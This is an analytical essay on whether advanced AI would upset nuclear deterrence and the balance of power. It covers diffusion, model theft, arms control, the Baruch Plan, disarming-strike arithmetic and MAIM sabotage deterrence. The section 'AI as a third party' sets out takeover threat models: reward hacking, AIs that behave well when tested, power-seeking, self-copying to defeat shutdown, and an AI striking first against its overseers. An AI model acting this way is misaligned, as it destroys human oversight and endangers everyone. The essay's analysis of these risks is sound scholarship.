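Hiroshima immediately showed what the bomb could do, but the balance of power changed more slowly. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and mutual assured destruction did not emerge until the 1960s. The analogy could therefore still hold if AI took some years to change the balance of power. The disagreement is over whether AI would take much more or much less time than the bomb did.

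Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of an economy and keeps improving as it spreads. *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) summarises his argument that such technologies drive long-term productivity growth through diffusion, and that great powers must harness them to dominate. Like Horowitz, Ding thinks using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because it had more ordinary engineers who could spread new machine tools through its industries.

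A general-purpose technology can take a long time to raise productivity, as electricity did. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had laid out their buildings around a single steam engine and its shafts, and they had to redesign them before motors paid off. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe expect the military effects of such technologies to be broad and delayed too, and to come partly through the productivity of the wider economy. OpenAI's paper on international security likewise finds that general advances and long-run economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons.

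In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that advanced AI would have sudden effects. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of two or three decades routed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. He reasons that if superintelligence packed decades of research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the coalition's did. Many AI researchers take the possibility of such acceleration seriously. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

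Much of this dispute depends on whether AI could do the work of its own adoption. Electricity could not redesign a factory or train an engineer. AI that can write the software, plan the production line and teach the staff would remove some of the delays that Ding describes, but not the time it takes to pour concrete, test a missile or persuade a navy to change its tactics. Effects that need only computers, such as cyberattacks, could therefore come suddenly even if effects that need factories came slowly. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google support Ding's view, because they suggest that even the developers use AI on much shorter tasks than the trend lines imply.

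CNAS divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases, without forecasting when AGI will arrive. First both states pursue AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it alone, and then both have it. Two of the mechanisms CNAS lists, loss of control and political upheaval, could weaken the state that has AGI. Stored nuclear weapons did little to the society that owned them, whereas AGI would operate inside its owner's economy from the start. CNAS also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That makes sense only if a Chinese monopoly would last long enough to matter, but not so long or so securely that theft would come too late.

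### Developers and copying

The early history of the atomic bomb is unusually good evidence about how states develop a powerful technology, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats their projects as something of a natural experiment. He warns that the history is "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map for AI.

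Government commitment did much to set the United States apart from the other countries, but it came late even there. For three years a badly run committee oversaw the American programme, and its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly over to ask what had happened to it. Once the US government committed itself, it spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three. At its peak the project employed one American in a thousand.

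AI developers raised money without waiting for any such decision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. An obstacle that held back the other four powers in Ord's study has therefore largely gone, and there are more competitors. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could afford to compete at the frontier today.

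Private control also complicates deterrence, which assumes that a government can decide to hold back and convince others that it will. A company may announce a breakthrough to please investors, and a foreign ministry may read the announcement as a statement of national intent. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from the technology industry, which they compare with earlier groups that had inside information and a reason to exaggerate foreign threats. The US Air Force, which made some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s, fits that description.

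Secrecy failed early in the nuclear case. After news broke in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea independently within about a week, and Joliot-Curie's team published. Soviet spies later obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union was short of the uranium it needed to build one. The head of its programme thought that uranium from defeated Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

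An AI model is a file of numbers, so a thief who copies it gets the finished product, though he still needs many chips to run it at scale. Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says that distillation and evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers follow closely, and that stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it would benefit from stopping them. Even that lead would be shorter than the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted four years.

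Advanced chips are the closest thing to uranium in AI. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord points out that low-grade ore was too common for such control to last. Better methods also made uranium easier to separate. Wartime teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on using centrifuges for this, but after the war small teams got them working with fairly minor changes, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as other methods. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to have a similar effect in AI, eventually letting people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Control over chips may therefore delay competitors, but it probably won't secure a permanent monopoly.

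A head start might be enough if the leader could use it to pull further ahead. A RAND report describes two possibilities. Rivals could imitate and invest until an early lead in AGI erodes, or AGI could let the leader stay ahead permanently. The first is more likely if AI is easy to copy, but in an intelligence explosion a stolen model might be obsolete by the time the thief had it running.

### The arms control "dead zone"

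Inspectors can enforce an arms control agreement only if they can check that a state is complying without learning too much else about it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this depends on whether the technology's military version looks different from its civilian version, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, so other states can count warships from a distance. Fuel for power stations and material for bombs come from similar machines, so inspectors have to go inside the plant, but they learn little there about the rest of the country's economy or armed forces, and governments have been willing to accept such inspections.

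Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and both economies and armed forces use AI widely. Software that plans a delivery company's routes, for example, can also plan an army's supplies. To check that a model had no forbidden military use, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the ways its owner uses it. Few governments would show a rival so much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of similarity and wide use the "dead zone" for arms control, and they conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would not work. CNAS (2022) was less pessimistic and thought that arms control might be possible in some cases, and that small steps could prepare for it. The two positions are compatible if those cases concern particular weapons or uses.

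Vaynman and Volpe reach roughly that conclusion. They give up on controlling AI itself and ask how it will change other weapons. AI will probably make many weapons harder to recognise. A drone that surveys crops could switch to battlefield reconnaissance with new software, and a warship with no crew doesn't need the cabins that would distinguish it from a cargo vessel. But governments can also create differences between military and civilian technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved their missiles into hardened silos for protection while their space programmes kept launching from above ground, so observers could tell the two apart.

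Vaynman and Volpe propose that a cartel of leading states and companies deliberately create such differences for AI. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI, or run it on distinct chips and isolated networks, and would accept regular audits. They would supply military AI only to outsiders that followed the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, already attaches safeguards to nuclear sales in this way.

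On this account, companies would join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, as they do for timber from well-managed forests. Companies can also lose business by staying out, which could have cost American chemical companies $600 million a year and was part of why they took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can make compliance cheaper by providing customs checks and detection tools that no company could run alone.

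The proposal has a large gap because a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners want them identified. A state that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off and call the system civilian, and inspectors could catch it only by examining civilian systems, which the scheme was meant to avoid. In a note, Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the incentive to cheat and say that a cartel requires secret leads to be short, the gains from cheating to be limited, and the first state to reach AGI not to gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. Those conditions exclude the decisive strategic advantage that most worries people about AGI, so a cartel might make competition in drones and missiles safer but would not address superintelligence.

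### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government formally proposed to give up its monopoly on the bomb. In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had taken his fears of an arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer leading its consultants, completed a plan for an international authority that would control uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic plants. This avoided the problem of telling civilian from military work, because any dangerous plant run by a nation would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, the plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

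Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, added punishments that no state could veto. He told the delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. Negotiations had failed by the end of the year. The UN commission lasted until 1952, according to the forum post *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

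Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this history for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They found that proposals that would normally have seemed naive could become official policy, and that people backed them for very different reasons, some cynical. The support of realists, who think first about national power, may have been crucial, but it was fragile. Policymakers muddled through with poor information and short-term aims. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it once had for international control.

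Zaidi and Dafoe judge the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so it is hard to say which change would have saved the plan. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore rely more on how officials behaved along the way than on the result.

Most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. AI is already commercially valuable, its accident risks are harder to picture, and verification is more difficult. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little, much as Brodie argued, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which extra AI capability would stop being useful. This difference matters most for deterrence because, without such a level, rivals have no natural point at which they can stop racing and feel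 safe.

It also mattered that the delegates of 1946 had just lived through a world war and knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders have felt less urgency about controlling information technologies because the harms are intangible and the uses ambiguous. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests were less directly opposed. They also described AI as broadly public compared with nuclear research, though that has become less true of the most advanced work.

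### AI as a third party

Rehman observes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. Even Kahn's Doomsday Machine would have done only what its builders had set it to do. The bomb's makers came closest to fearing their own creation during the Manhattan Project, when some worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, an episode Ord includes among his lessons. The physicists compared the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and concluded that it would die out. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for advanced AI, because nobody can reliably work out a system's goals from its design.

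Rendall and colleagues add losing control of the AI to the two older dangers of an arms race, that a rival wins or that the race starts a war. Scholars of international relations call the world anarchic because no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could end that anarchy by putting itself at the top. But if its superintelligence escaped control, the AI "might itself become the hierarch".

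Their case begins with training, in which developers reward a system for what it does, even though many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Some current systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. Leading systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. They then argue that power, resources and survival would help a system achieve almost any goal. Neorealist scholars similarly argue that states seek power because they cannot rely on anyone else to protect them. An AI that seeks power could harm people without being hostile to them, just as, in Stephen Hawking's comparison, people who flood an anthill to build a dam have nothing against ants.

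Researchers are divided on how likely this is. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it does not help to estimate it. Fearon's point also counts against confident claims about what a superintelligence would do.

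If an AI did have such goals, people might be able to stop it only before it became superintelligent, and the AI might know this too. This creates the security dilemma between people and AI. Schelling's threshold rule shows how strong the pressure to strike first could be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people lose 100 if the AI seizes control and 5 if they shut it down. If a shutdown is certain to work, they should order one as soon as they think the chance of a seizure is above 5 percent. An AI that knew this would have little reason to wait for them to become suspicious.

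Suppose the AI has copied itself elsewhere, so that a shutdown works only half the time and a failed attempt leads it to seize control. The expected loss from trying is then half of 5 plus half of 100, or 52.5, so the threshold rises to 52.5 percent. Both states in the nuclear example could protect their forces in this way, but here only the AI can. People would have no second strike to deter it once it no longer needed them to run its power stations and chip factories.

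The comparison with states also fails in a more hopeful way, because developers choose how they train an AI, while nobody in Washington could redesign the Soviet leadership. A system that did not object to being shut down would have no reason to strike first, so there would be no dilemma. The danger would therefore come from an engineering failure, whereas no state can remove anarchy by itself. But a rival could cause that failure. Rehman warns that corrupted data meant to deceive an adversary's AI might also disable the features that keep that AI under control.

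For the two governments, the possibility of a third party changes what counts as winning. Aschenbrenner thinks it strengthens the case for racing, because a country with a large lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then be willing to slow down. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research and to favor whoever takes the fewest precautions. Leaders who think losing to a rival is as bad as losing control of the AI may accept that risk anyway, just as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

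Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because each side benefits if whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to control it. Schelling's advice to buy a distrustful partner a padlock rests on the same logic. The Pentagon tried something similar in 1962, when John McNaughton publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit them too. But unlike a lock, which does not make a warhead more powerful, some of the methods that make AI follow instructions have also made it more useful, which gives a government a reason to keep them to itself.

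## Could advanced AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A government that built superintelligence and kept control of it would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would seem to need a way to destroy those weapons, intercept them or prevent their launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who builds it first. The winner of the race will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds, and if AGI threatens it, nuclear states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever is ahead.

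### The case that it could

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. He argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces without losing many of its own people. Better sensors and data analysis would locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are safe today because no enemy can find them all. Swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had built much new hardware.

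In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also fear that AI could locate submarines and launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) share much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but reach the opposite policy conclusion. They add that autonomous weapons could strike command systems very quickly and could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line.

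The strategist Paul Bracken argues that part of this has already happened. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he writes that until quite recently nobody could reliably track moving targets such as submarines and many missiles, but that AI combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones now provides a way to do so. He compares this with American car insurers, which give a discount to customers who install an app. The insurer learns from the phone's movements how each customer drives, and can tell when a teenager has taken the wheel. An army could similarly piece together a missile launcher's habits from many weak clues. But the comparison suits a submarine less well than a launcher that uses roads and radios, because a submarine's crew works hard to give off no signal at all.

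Even if submarines are safe now, they have to stay safe for decades. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerates science, ships that take so long to replace may be unable to stay ahead of an adversary's new methods. The paper also suggests constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

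### What superiority buys against a nuclear state

Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He begins by asking what military superiority is worth. Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons let a state devastate its enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the attacker's, and therefore on its population, economy and allies. A state with a secure second-strike capability doesn't need to match its enemy in any of these.

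Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme. Fearon infers that even a country made vastly richer by AGI could not use that wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed state.

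But nobody invaded North Korea between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had China as an ally, and Seoul was within range of its conventional weapons. The case shows that a weak state can deter strong ones, but not how much its nuclear weapons contributed. The argument also assumes that those nuclear weapons would survive an attack, which Aschenbrenner disputes.

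If nuclear arsenals would survive an attack, they change how a conflict works. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the conventional battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. Schelling makes the same point with the image of someone rocking a boat that both sides are in. On this account, Kim Jong Un would outbid a much stronger opponent that tried to overthrow him, because he cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

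The auction also shows that AGI could help its owner when a rival's stakes are too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib point out that this is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state with AGI-designed conventional forces might win many such wars. If China had those forces, Goldstein and Salib think the United States could lose its power to police the globe but not its ability to defend its own territory. Fearon concedes something similar about marginal territory, and thinks an early lead in AI targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. These losses would be serious, but well short of Bostrom's "complete world domination".

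### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Fearon argues that a state could escape the auction altogether only with a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would be very demanding because it would have to destroy every weapon. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is that chance raised to the 200th power.

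| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 28,500 | 10 |
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

An attacker that is 99 percent reliable will probably fail, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable will probably succeed. This difference greatly changes how large a prize would make a first strike worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the minimum as *D*(1 − π)/π, plus an allowance for any fixed cost of acting, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails. If the chance of success is 13 percent, the prize must be worth about six and a half times the damage. At 82 percent, a little over a fifth of the damage is enough. The paper then assumes that AGI brings absolute domination and that no second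 strike is possible, so its conclusions about the AI race depend on the question that Fearon and Aschenbrenner dispute.

The table assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often share a cause. Suppose the 200 weapons are on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine. On average two weapons still survive, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 13 to 90 percent, because the attacker has to succeed only ten times instead of 200. If the attack misses any submarine, at least 20 weapons survive. A defender is therefore less likely to lose everything if it spreads its weapons over many hiding places.

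A shared cause can also work against the attacker. If there is a 5 percent chance that the defender has found a decoy that defeats the attacker's whole method of detection, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 percent, however reliable everything else becomes. The attacker cannot measure that 5 percent because it cannot rehearse against the real force. Fearon stresses this problem. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and he cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds. An attacker might therefore be in the 99.9 percent row of the table without any way to know it.

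Fearon is less convincing when he treats a first strike and a missile defence as alternatives, because an attacker could use both. If a strike destroys 99 percent of the weapons and a defence stops 90 percent of those that survive, one weapon in a thousand gets through on average. For an arsenal of about 200 weapons, the chance that none gets through is 82 percent, even though neither system is perfect. This calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, but a good decoy might fool both.

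A defence would have to be far better if it were the only protection against a full attack. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies reported stopping 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through. Fearon adds that attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, deploy cheap decoys, or deliver weapons without missiles.

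He thinks cyberattacks on command systems would not defeat deterrence by themselves. Damage to communications is usually temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Nuclear states already keep much of their command equipment disconnected from outside networks, and they could isolate it more thoroughly. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons rely on old and fairly simple technology, which gives hackers less to exploit.

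### Can a computer lift the fog of war?

An attacker has to know where 200 weapons are before it can destroy them. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that by 2025 it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the surface of the earth. That date has passed, and Russian and Ukrainian troops still waste ammunition on each other's decoys. Edward Geist of RAND argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such predictions fail because of problems that better computers will not solve.

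In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) explains the two main reasons. One is that information may be false, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted a report. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to discount, but cannot get that theory from the data because the data themselves are in doubt.

The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Sensor fusion means combining reports from many sensors into one picture, and many different pictures may fit the same reports. If 20 contacts at sea might each be a submarine or a decoy, there are about a million ways to sort them. With 40 contacts, there are about a trillion. These numbers matter only when one judgement affects another, for example because a single submarine may have caused two of the contacts. Additional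 sensors rule out some pictures but also add reports to reconcile.

Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon extended this approach in a 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. They set out a preliminary framework for finding the limits that computational complexity and the laws of physics place on AGI. The framework is appealing because it doesn't require knowing how a superintelligence would think, since a task that no possible computer can do is also impossible for a superintelligent one.

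But very few results of this kind apply directly to a real task. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory mostly describes how completely general methods perform as problems grow without limit, and so tells us nothing practical about what AI can do. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that arguments from complexity theory also ignore the extra resources an AI could use and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Protein folding supports the objection. In the 1990s computer scientists proved simplified versions of the problem intractable in the worst case, yet AI now predicts the shapes of many proteins very well, because natural proteins are not the worst case.

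Lin acknowledges this limit in Geist's argument. Commanders may meet only average cases, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work than the best one. These points help an attacker less than they might seem to. A navy can use decoys and deception to bring its enemy closer to the worst case, whereas proteins do not adapt to defeat the software that models them. A delivery company can accept a nearly optimal route that is 2 percent longer than the shortest, but an attacker that misses 2 percent of 200 weapons leaves four. The theory gives reason to doubt that more sensors and faster computers will be enough against an opponent trying to confuse them, though it does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible.

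### Hiders and finders

In what strategists call the hider-finder contest, forces try to hide from the systems that search for them. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute describes how AI could help both sides. A finder might use it to detect a submarine's faint wake or the tiny temperature change the submarine leaves in the water. A hider might use it to insert fake objects into satellite images, or to run underwater drones that imitate a submarine and change their signatures as the search changes. Geist calls large systems of deception "fog-of-war machines". Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book describes them as combinations of deepfakes, false signals and radar deception that exploit an enemy's blind spots.

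Lin argues that a state hiding its nuclear forces has an important advantage over a state trying to find them, because it knows its own forces and can test countermeasures on them in secret. The searching state has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Lin notes that air forces responded to radar by flying bombers lower, jamming the signals and dropping strips of material that produced false echoes. The superpowers responded to missile defences by putting several warheads on each missile and adding decoys. Lin thinks it absurd to expect a nuclear state to let its second-strike forces become vulnerable without responding.

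However, a state can respond only to a danger it has noticed. The Soviet Union's early missile submarines were noisy, and for years the US Navy tracked many of them with microphones on the seabed. The Soviet navy learned how easily they could be tracked partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who began selling secrets in the late 1960s, and it later built much quieter submarines. In 2015 Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that American forces had been better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars had believed. The Soviet Union did eventually catch up, as Lin's argument predicts, but for a long time its submarines had been less safe than it thought.

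AI could shorten that period or make it more dangerous. Rehman expects leads to be fleeting and hard to assess while they last, and Bracken agrees that others soon copy or counter any technical advantage. But a brief lead might be enough for a first strike if the state that held it knew about it and was ready to use it. In a 2026 paper on nuclear risk, Perry World House argues that how fast AI changes matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it. The need to absorb new technology slows attackers, who would have to build and coordinate a large new system. It also slows defenders, though many of their remedies are simpler. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them.

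### "AGI Calvinball"

One could reply to each of these remedies that AGI would defeat it too. Fearon calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He illustrates it with a sample exchange. If AGI could seize control of a country's nuclear command system, the country could cut the system off from outside networks. If AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, Fearon has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems. If AGI perfected missile defence, states would find ways to deliver weapons without missiles. He replies "That would really be something" to the suggestion that AGI could detect all of those too.

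He argues that if analysts may assume any capability that physics permits, no defence can be good enough and there is nothing left to analyse. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguards could make even one's own government trustworthy with godlike powers. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants democracies to win the race to build a technology that he thinks could bring permanent dictatorship.

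Fearon therefore tries to set some limits on what AGI could do. It will not travel faster than light. It cannot foresee which plan of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the general gives the order. It also cannot predict whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028, because that depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. Building even a brilliantly designed weapon requires factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

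He admits that these limits are loose, and some help a deterrent less than others. Randomness, for example, doesn't protect against observation. If a captain chooses a submarine's course by tossing a coin, an enemy can't predict it, but an enemy that can see the submarine doesn't need to. The fact that an attacker can't fully rehearse is a stronger limit, because it applies to any method of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

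A threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, so the reply that Rendall and colleagues make with the example of viruses applies here too. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla might worry about larger gorillas but not about rifles. Blackett made a similar mistake about small hydrogen bombs.

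The reply weakens Fearon's flat statement that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", because people's failure to imagine a way to defeat deterrence is poor evidence that a much more intelligent system could not find one. But it does not show that attackers would benefit more than defenders. An unimagined technology could help hide weapons or help find them, and Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might make nuclear forces more survivable in some respects. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake people make about AI is to underrate how much it could change, followed by supposing it can do anything.

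Fearon's case does not hold if AGI allows "highly effective targeted mind control", a possibility he treats as fanciful but which deserves more attention. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Out-persuading experts is far short of controlling a missile crew, but it is evidence of progress in that direction, and no law of physics rules out going further. Even if computers are isolated from networks, the people who use them can still be lied to, bribed or blackmailed.

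### Dangerous ways to save a deterrent

States that fear for their deterrents are likely to protect them, sometimes in dangerous ways. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if AI-guided drones made assassination much easier, the government might give more people that authority. Other countries might build systems that launch automatically after an attack on their leaders. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and risk a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that no missile defence could prevent. Such a threat would be close to the Doomsday Machine that Kahn imagined and rejected.

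Some states have already moved in this direction. Rehman writes that Russia reportedly maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defence also seem to have encouraged work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

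Building more weapons is the more familiar response, and it now faces fewer limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and France announced an increase in its arsenal the following month. The United States is planning a large missile defence called Golden Dome. Extra warheads alone would add only modest protection against a very capable attacker. In the earlier calculation, if an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon, doubling the force to 400 weapons lowers its chance of destroying them all only from 82 to 67 percent. Adding a second kind of hiding place might protect the force better, because one breakthrough in detection would be less likely to expose both.

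AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't enable any state to disarm another in a first strike. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI will leave leaders less time to decide and may distort the information they rely on. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear that the other is about to attack. Such fears might also prompt a state to attack a rival's AI programme. Automatic launch protects a state against an attack that kills its leaders, but it would make the crisis worse because there may be no time to correct a false alarm.

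## Could threats of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack the AI programme that threatened it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the prospect of such attacks could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the most direct attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI.

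### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence will threaten to sabotage the project, and will act if the threat fails, because its own survival is at stake. The rival may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone, including the rival's allies, if it doesn't. The rival expects sabotage and holds back, and the state does the same because its own projects are just as exposed to sabotage.

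In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They distinguish this from present practice, in which people use AI to speed up their own research. They consider a recursion the most plausible route to dominance. They also see it as a plausible way to lose control, because AI systems would design their successors with little human supervision.

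On this view, sabotage is a realistic threat because advanced AI is easy to attack. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore present MAIM partly as a description of the world, which they say is already approaching something like MAD. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats such a regime as a possible default, and notes that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology.

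The possible attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, which the three authors think are probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might also threaten targets unrelated to AI. As on Kahn's ladder, the lower rungs give an opponent the chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed bombing data centres in TIME magazine in 2023, to enforce an international moratorium on frontier AI. MAIM could begin without a treaty because it relies on each government's fear for itself.

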